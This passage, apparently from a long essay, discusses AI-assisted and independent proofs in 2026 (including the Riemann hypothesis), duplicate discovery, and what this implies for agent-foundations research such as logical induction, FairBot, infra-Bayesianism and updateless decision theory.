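A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI on a proof for a still wider family, the Hecke L-functions. The announcement prompted the draft's release, though newspapers understandably presented the two results as a tie. According to Rzeczpospolita's Polish-language article *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Masullo had been working on the problem for nearly twelve years, since the first year of his doctorate, and planned another year of work. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. Conrad said they released it because silence would have encouraged the belief that people can't be creative without AI.

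Masullo's draft derives a formula that connects the positions of the zeros with arithmetic, and its introduction sketches how to get from there to the hypothesis. But the draft is unfinished at the most important point, since on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy is correct. In late November, TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* still described the problems as unanswered, and there has been no report since that Masullo has repaired the proof.

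For now, the Riemann hypothesis has one proof and one long, serious attempt. The attempt may still turn out to contain a proof. Specialists thought that Heegner's proof had a gap too, and were slow to discover how small it was. If the attempt does contain a proof, its main ideas will count as independent, because Masullo had shared the manuscript with other mathematicians months before Alpöge finished. Any repair will be harder to classify, because Masullo now knows that the hypothesis is true and other people have used AI systems to show him where to look for mistakes.

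How much time Alpöge and Claude saved depends on who else was close to a proof. If Masullo's strategy works, they may have saved only a year or two. If it doesn't, the most likely rival was another AI company. OpenAI had tried the remaining Millennium problems in September, evidently without proving this one, and its systems had improved on the result by the end of that month. A delay of many years therefore seems unlikely.

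Specialists did not expect this. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that forecasters with good records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One way to identify a singleton is to ask experts whether anyone else was close. Their answers now depend on how well they can judge both their colleagues and the AI systems.

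### Seven hundred manuscripts in October

In October OpenAI released 722 preprints at once, containing 706 significant results by Understanding AI's count. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) gives reasons for caution. Most of the preprints are unreadable by journal standards. By the middle of the month OpenAI had withdrawn at least three because of computational errors and corrected another twelve. OpenAI claims to have checked about 42% of the preprints in Lean, but an AI system translated the statements from English, and such translations aren't always reliable. A Lean proof may therefore be valid but prove something slightly different from what the preprint claims. Alpöge's proof avoided that risk because other people had written the formal statement years before.

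It is unclear whether anyone has counted how many of the 722 were already in the literature. About three in ten apparent discoveries by AI systems on the register of Erdős problems turned out to be repeats, and the same rate here would mean more than two hundred. That is probably too many, since OpenAI presumably chose problems that more people had studied than the average Erdős problem, and it had reason to search the literature carefully first. But even a tenth of that rate would mean about twenty repeats. A useful first step would be to draw fifty preprints at random and give each to a specialist and to an AI system from another company to look for earlier proofs.

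The release must also have prevented some duplicates. Suppose the other people working on each problem had a combined solving rate of 0.05 a year. If the results had stayed secret, about 35 of the problems would have had an independent proof within a year. Now the groups that would have found those proofs will either give up or finish proofs that nobody can call independent.

As with Merton's multiples, the total number of attempts is unknown, since companies and mathematicians mostly report the problems that their systems solve. Anthropic did describe Claude's failure with the Riemann hypothesis in August, and Ragavan described his five inconclusive rounds. But nobody knows how many other people asked a model about unclonable encryption after the Berkeley talk and got nothing. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing language models on conjectures drawn at random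 from research papers. Its instructions for checking proofs also deal with contamination. If a proposed proof mentions that someone has since settled the conjecture, the checker must decide whether the proof relies on that result.

### Constructions, but few definitions

People had already stated every problem in these cases. Broadbent and Lord had defined what unclonable encryption must achieve, Erdős had asked about unit distances, and the Clay Institute had published exact statements of its problems. In a table of what they used AI for, Ananth and colleagues answer "no" for asking the research question and "yes" for everything else, from finding the approach to checking for mistakes.

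The encryption scheme is the closest an AI system came to producing a definition. It is a new object that somebody had to think of, but there was a test for whether it was any good, and people looking for a new framework lack such a test. It was also nearly a repeat of a construction by Broadbent and her collaborators. The model may have found it independently, or their paper may have been in its training data. The overlap came to light because Ananth remembered seeing the construction before. With definitions in general, there may be nobody who remembers the earlier work.

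Alpöge's proof might contain a framework. In March 2026, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it seemed to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two areas of it. Early readers say that a central idea of the proof is to carry methods from the proof of the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers, which sounds like a connection of that kind. Nobody will know whether the 17 million lines also contain concepts that other people want to use until someone extracts them. Several people are already working on shorter versions.

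None of the releases is known for a definition that other mathematicians have adopted. That fits the claim that new definitions attract fewer rivals, but it may only reflect what companies ask for. To demonstrate or train a system, a company needs problems whose answers a person or a program can check, which rules out most definitions. It is also too early for a new definition to have caught on, since the oldest result here dates from May.

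### Whitty's forecast

In 2014, Whitty expected computer proof to make simultaneous discovery rarer. This was reasonable when only a few specialists could produce a computer-assisted proof like Fowler's.

The 2026 cases suggest that whether simultaneous proofs occur depends on who can use the AI model. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved its version of Navier–Stokes with models that nobody outside the company could use, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. In those cases, nobody is known to have finished a second complete proof before learning of the first. Ragavan and Sahai used a model that was on sale, and they tied. The probability model gave the same contrast between a tool available to every group and one available to a single group.

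AI sharpens this contrast by speeding up the work. Suppose each of five groups with a new public model would solve a problem in about a month, and the first to finish needs a week to check the proof and write it up. The chance that another group finishes during that week is 60%. If only one group has the model and the others keep their old solving rates, the chance is less than 0.1%. Even with public access, the second proof would come more than a week after the first on average, and the chance of a gap as short as 3 hours and 18 minutes would be about one in fifty.

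Four cases are too few to confirm any of this, and ties between ordinary users may be much more common than they seem. The tie over unclonable encryption became known partly because a doctoral student knew both sides. The journalist who wrote about it was also connected, because the speaker at the Berkeley talk had belonged to his laboratory. Similar pairs in other fields may end as merged papers without anyone outside noticing.

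Private models don't stay private for long, either. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten new results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. By the time Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai had merged their papers, they were using Astra to proofread them. If OpenAI had held back those results until the release, some of its customers would probably have tried the same ten problems in the first week.

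## What the record implies for theoretical alignment research

Agent foundations uses mostly mathematics and philosophy to study what rational agents are and how they reason. The few dozen people who work on it hope it will help make advanced AI safe. Many have had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and they post their work on LessWrong, an online forum, at least as often as they publish it in journals. Some choose problems partly by whether anyone else would soon solve them, which is why Wentworth wanted a list of singletons. If someone who proves a stated conjecture is easier to replace than someone who finds a new definition, it matters whether this field produces proofs or definitions.

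### What the field has produced

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Under its rules, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it, and in logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

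*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no trader who uses a quickly computable strategy and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for every n. A trader who sold one share for each n would collect 15 cents per share and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining an average of 5 cents a share without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to move the price towards 10 cents.

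They then proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. For any given trader, one can always find prices at which the trader doesn't want to trade. For example, if a trader buys more as the price falls further below 40 cents and sells more as it rises further above, that price is 40 cents. Each day, the algorithm combines more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

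"Logical Induction" contributed both a new definition and a proof. Philosophers and computer scientists had wanted a theory of mathematical uncertainty for decades, but, as Garrabrant and colleagues wrote, "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had asked for, some of which are provably incompatible. They designed their algorithm to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, which are two of the seventeen, and ten more followed. Once they had written down the criterion, whether any algorithm meets it was a well-posed question, but a rival working before then would have had to come up with the question as well as the answer.

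Another result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the players with programs that can read each other's code. They wanted a program that would cooperate with others like itself but that no opponent could exploit.

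One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let P be the statement that they cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The usual axioms of arithmetic can prove this implication, and Martin Löb published a proof in 1955 that whenever they can prove "if P is provable, then P", they can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and the two FairBots cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

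FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this check, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against the always-defecting program only if there is no proof that the program cooperates. Such a proof would make arithmetic inconsistent, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

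The paper ends with a list of open problems, and solving several of them requires a concept. One is whether there is a "natural, nonvacuous, and nontrivial definition of optimality" for programs of this kind. A proof alone can't settle that, because someone has to judge what is natural. The paper shows that the simplest definition, doing best against every opponent, fails because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

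Finite factored sets are closer to a pure definition. Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) is about inferring from data which of two variables came first. He describes a finite set of possible worlds by a list of factors, so that choosing a value for each factor picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and X comes before Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's and at least one more.

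Suppose two yes-or-no variables X and Y are correlated, and let Z record whether they differ. If the data show that X and Z are independent, we conclude that their histories share no factor. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or Z. None is in Z's, so all are in Y's. By the same reasoning, all of Z's factors are also in Y's history. Y's history is therefore larger than X's, so X came before Y. In the standard approach, which Judea Pearl developed, a correlation between two variables does not by itself show which came first.

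Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced on LessWrong in 2020, is for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe fully. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of probability distributions over the possibilities, rather than the single one a Bayesian agent uses, and judges each action by its worst average result under any of them. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $1 if a randomly drawn ball is red is worth about 33 cents. The same bet on black could be worth anything from nothing to 67 cents, so the agent values it at nothing.

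Much of the theory is about learning. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent also keeps track of what it would have received had it observed something else, because otherwise it might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

Each of these four works introduced a definition and proved something about it. None settled a conjecture that the wider field was already trying to prove.

### Program equilibrium and updateless decision theory

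The field's known duplicates are also mostly definitions, and the other discoverers worked in economics, computer science and philosophy. Barasz and colleagues give much of the history of their subject. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard later each described a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) dates McAfee's paper to 1984 and Howard's to 1988. Ariel Rubinstein included a version in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Moshe Tennenholtz published another in 2004.

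Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The code-matching program forms an equilibrium with itself, because against it an identical program gets 2 and any other gets at most 1. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect.

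It is unclear how many of these discoveries were independent. Barasz and colleagues write that Tennenholtz "reproduced" the earlier result, which leaves open whether he knew of it. If neither he nor Rubinstein knew of it, the same small idea was found independently four times in twenty years. One would expect this when a result is easy to discover but hard to look up, as with the semiregular tilings.

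FairBot has no such history. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that it cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues printed his proof with permission. Löb's theorem was already known when McAfee wrote in 1984, so in principle anyone could have found the proof from then on. If outsiders had together solved the problem at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that none of them would find the proof in 25 years would have been only about 8%. Their rate was probably lower, either because the step is hard or because few people knew both game theory and the logic of provability.

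The other duplicate is updateless decision theory. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. One of his examples was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had posted that March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The puzzle is whether you should pay when the coin has landed heads.

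Under the two standard theories of rational choice, the answer is no. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Under either theory, it makes sense to promise payment before the toss, as LessWrong's entry on *updateless decision theory* explains, but there is nothing to gain by paying once the coin has landed.

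Dai asked what an AI should do if it can read its own code. He answered that it should treat its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside the predictor. It should then choose the output that does best on average over all the possibilities it started with, including those it now knows to be false. In his example the AI begins with $100. An AI disposed to pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while one disposed to refuse has $100 either way. Paying remains the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

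The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached nearly the same rule from another direction. Three other philosophers had argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves to a plan, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009, published in a journal in 2010), Meacham suggested rejecting that argument and described a "cohesive" decision theory. It tells you to follow whichever complete strategy looked best according to your initial beliefs and preferences, which amounts to doing what you would have bound yourself to do. Meacham used the theory mainly as a counterexample and discussed its merits mostly in a footnote.

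Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post. If it already contained the cohesive rule, Meacham was first. There is no sign that either knew of the other's work at the time. Dai's original rule chose the best response to the input the program had received, while Meacham's chose a whole strategy. A February 2010 revision of Dai's theory chose a whole strategy too. Dai's theory also covers copies and logically equivalent programs, which Meacham's does not address.

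Dai later wrote that he found it curious that academics had neither adopted nor reinvented his ideas. A philosopher replied by pointing to Meacham and to Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of "resolute choice", which has its own section in a standard encyclopedia's introduction to the subject. Dai agreed that Meacham's theory looked equivalent to an updateless version of the standard theories, but maintained that no academic had combined this with the idea of choosing the output of an algorithm. Both positions seem reasonable to me, since academics had arrived at the more general part of the theory but, as far as anyone has found, not the rest.

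Dai may still have saved LessWrong readers some time, since they were unlikely to come across a rule that a philosopher had mostly discussed in a footnote. So the delay can be short for philosophy and long for AI researchers who don't read its journals.

### Is it harder to replace the person who states the problem?

The main reason to work on definitions is that a definition has to come from someone who notices that one is missing, whereas anyone can attempt a stated problem or hand it to an AI system. Definitions also give other people problems to work on. After *Logical Induction* defined its criterion, a logician with no interest in AI could have looked for a faster algorithm that meets it.

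Some people on LessWrong go further and argue that novel research must look unpromising to outsiders, or somebody would have done it already. One user objected that people also neglect problems whose value is easy to see, because working on them brings little status. His example was the airborne spread of common viruses. He also thought that Pearl's work on causation could have been done twenty years earlier. If he is right, a theorist can also find neglected problems among those already stated.

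The shortage of duplicate discoveries in agent foundations is only weak evidence that definitions are less likely than proofs to be found independently. Suppose each competent person has a 0.05% chance per year of finding a particular result. If thirty people work in the field, the chance of a second discovery within a year of the first is about 1.5%. With three thousand people, the expected number of further discoveries in that year would be 1.5, and the chance of at least one would be about 78%. The small number of people explains the lack of duplicates whether the result is a definition or a proof.

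A low rate of independent rediscovery does mean that a researcher in a small field is hard to replace, whatever the reason for the low rate. But this is equally true of someone who proves a theorem that only thirty people care about. It is a reason for a theorist to work in a neglected field, but not to work on definitions rather than theorems there. The researcher also stops being hard to replace if the field grows or outsiders take an interest.

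A framework with one discoverer may also have few users, as one of Wentworth's readers suspected of the surreal numbers. Suppose a new framework has a 5% chance of being useful and a 95% chance that nobody else would develop it within three years. Its author then has a less than 5% chance of making a useful difference. For a proof with a 50% chance of being useful and a 30% chance that nobody else would find it in that time, the chance is 15%.

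Some of the field's frameworks do have users. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on logical induction, which it calls "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to derive cooperation between programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies Appel and Kosoy's theory to learning agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites two related papers by Kosoy, one published in a leading machine learning journal and the other at a major conference on learning theory. These are signs of interest from researchers, but they don't show that any framework has made an AI system safer.

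Infra-Bayesianism also shows that a neighbouring field may already have much of a new theory. Daniel Ellsberg made urns like the one above famous in 1961, and since the 1980s economists have had a theory of choosing the option whose worst average result is best. The 2026 paper on infra-Bayesian agents cites Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which already used sets of distributions. The new part is mostly the account of how such agents learn and keep to their plans. The inventors of infra-Bayesianism therefore added something new, but less than a historian would credit them with by counting the whole theory as a singleton.

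Related work preceded logical induction as well. In 1967 Ian Hacking asked for a weaker version of the betting arguments that support probability theory. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock published a learning method based on betting markets in 2012, and Scott Aaronson argued a year later that any account of logical uncertainty needs the theory of computational complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues cite all of them. Others therefore had most of the ingredients by 2013. Nobody is known to have been combining them, but the literature was small and spread over philosophy, statistics and computer science, so researchers working on the problem might not have known of one another.

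Before developing a definition, theorists can ask specialists in two or three neighbouring fields whether they recognise it. This is likely to work better than searching the literature for alignment's own terms. Theorists can also write up results where those specialists will see them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has said that it was unclear to her exactly what updateless decision theory and its relatives were, because nobody had written them up as precisely as the standard theories. Until someone writes up an idea precisely, others can't build on it or recognise it as a duplicate.

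### Results that are needed by a certain date

Alignment theorists have to think about timing more than most mathematicians do. A theory of how advanced AI should reason is much less useful if it arrives after people have built the AI. The chance that a result would still be missing when somebody needs it therefore matters more than the average delay.

Suppose other people would need eight years on average to find a result, and it matters only if it arrives within three. If their solving rate is constant at 1/8 a year, the chance that they would miss the deadline is

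e^(−3/8) ≈ 69%.

If AI systems cut the average wait from eight years to six months, the chance becomes e^(−6), or about 0.2%. Counting only the time before the deadline, a theorist who finds the result straight away brings it forward by an average of two and a half years when the average wait is eight years, and by six months when it is six months. A six-month gain still has some value if other work depends on the result, but hardly any if all that matters is having it by the end of the third year.

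The chance that the result would still be missing at the deadline depends on when AI systems become able to do the work. It is 1.6% if the wait takes one year to fall to six months, and about 11% if that takes two years. A theorist who expects AI systems to gain this ability should first do the work they will learn to do last, even if other problems are individually more important.

Uncertainty about the solving rate can also lower the chance that others would miss the deadline. An average wait of eight years might mean that the problem is equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of one year, or hard, with an average of fifteen. The chance that others would miss the deadline is then 43% instead of 69%, because an easy problem would nearly always be solved in time.

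The theorist must also succeed. Someone who works independently of everyone else and has a 20% chance of finding the result in time has about a 14% chance of making the difference in the original example and about a 0.05% chance in the AI example. However, duplication is less wasteful when the chance of success is low. If two teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the first raises the chance of a solution from zero to 20%, and the second raises it to 36%. The second team adds 16 percentage points, only a fifth less than it would add if it were the only team. Merton's doubts about funding only one team per problem therefore apply most strongly in a field where most projects fail.

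### Which problems to leave to AI systems

The six-month figure is an assumption, and the evidence for it varies a lot with how people choose the problems. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reports OpenAI's claim that it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems its model Astra solved that summer. Those problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He adds that we don't know how many other problems the company spent that much on without success.

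*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures the success rate of AI systems on a fixed set of open problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his website for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

If AI systems would settle 3% of a field's stated questions in six months on average, and the rest still take eight years on average, the chance that a typical result would be missing after three years falls only from 69% to 67%. If they would settle half the questions that quickly, the chance falls to 34%.

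The 3% may be too pessimistic for agent foundations. People had been giving Erdős problems to AI systems for months, so those still open in August 2026 were the ones the systems had failed to solve. A question in agent foundations may have had only two or three serious attempts. The systems will also improve over three years, and a laboratory that wanted an answer could spend far more than $300.

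Nobody seems to have announced that an AI system has settled a stated question in agent foundations. We can't infer much from this about what the systems can do, because it is unclear how many people have tried and because many of the open problems have no formal statement that Lean could check. Proving that FairBot cooperates with itself would have been a good test in 2010, since the claim is precise and the proof is short, but finding a natural definition of optimality is too imprecise a problem to be a good test even today.

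Researchers who have written about the division of labour tend to want people to keep the less precise work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that conceptual alignment research will be harder to automate safely than experimental research, because people will find its output harder to judge. The same year, Dai argued that safety researchers should favour problems that company leaders and officials have trouble seeing. Companies are unlikely to release a system while a danger they understand remains unsolved, so they have their own reasons to work on the obvious ones.

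These arguments support leaving well-posed lemmas to AI systems and having people choose the definitions, at least for now. But they depend on definitions being hard to check, and the definitions people choose are hard to check too. Agent foundations has no agreed test for whether finite factored sets were a better idea than some alternative Garrabrant didn't think of. Theorists may be hard to replace in this work partly because nobody can tell when they have succeeded.

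AI systems could help theorists find good definitions before the systems are good at inventing concepts. Much of the evidence for the logical induction criterion is that ten desirable properties follow from it, and the appendices proving such properties run to about fifty pages. A theorist whose AI system could write and check proofs like these in a few days might try a dozen rival criteria and keep the one that implies the most. Good definitions would then be easier to recognise and quicker to find. Every other theorist with access to such a system would benefit too, so the solving rate for definitions would also rise.
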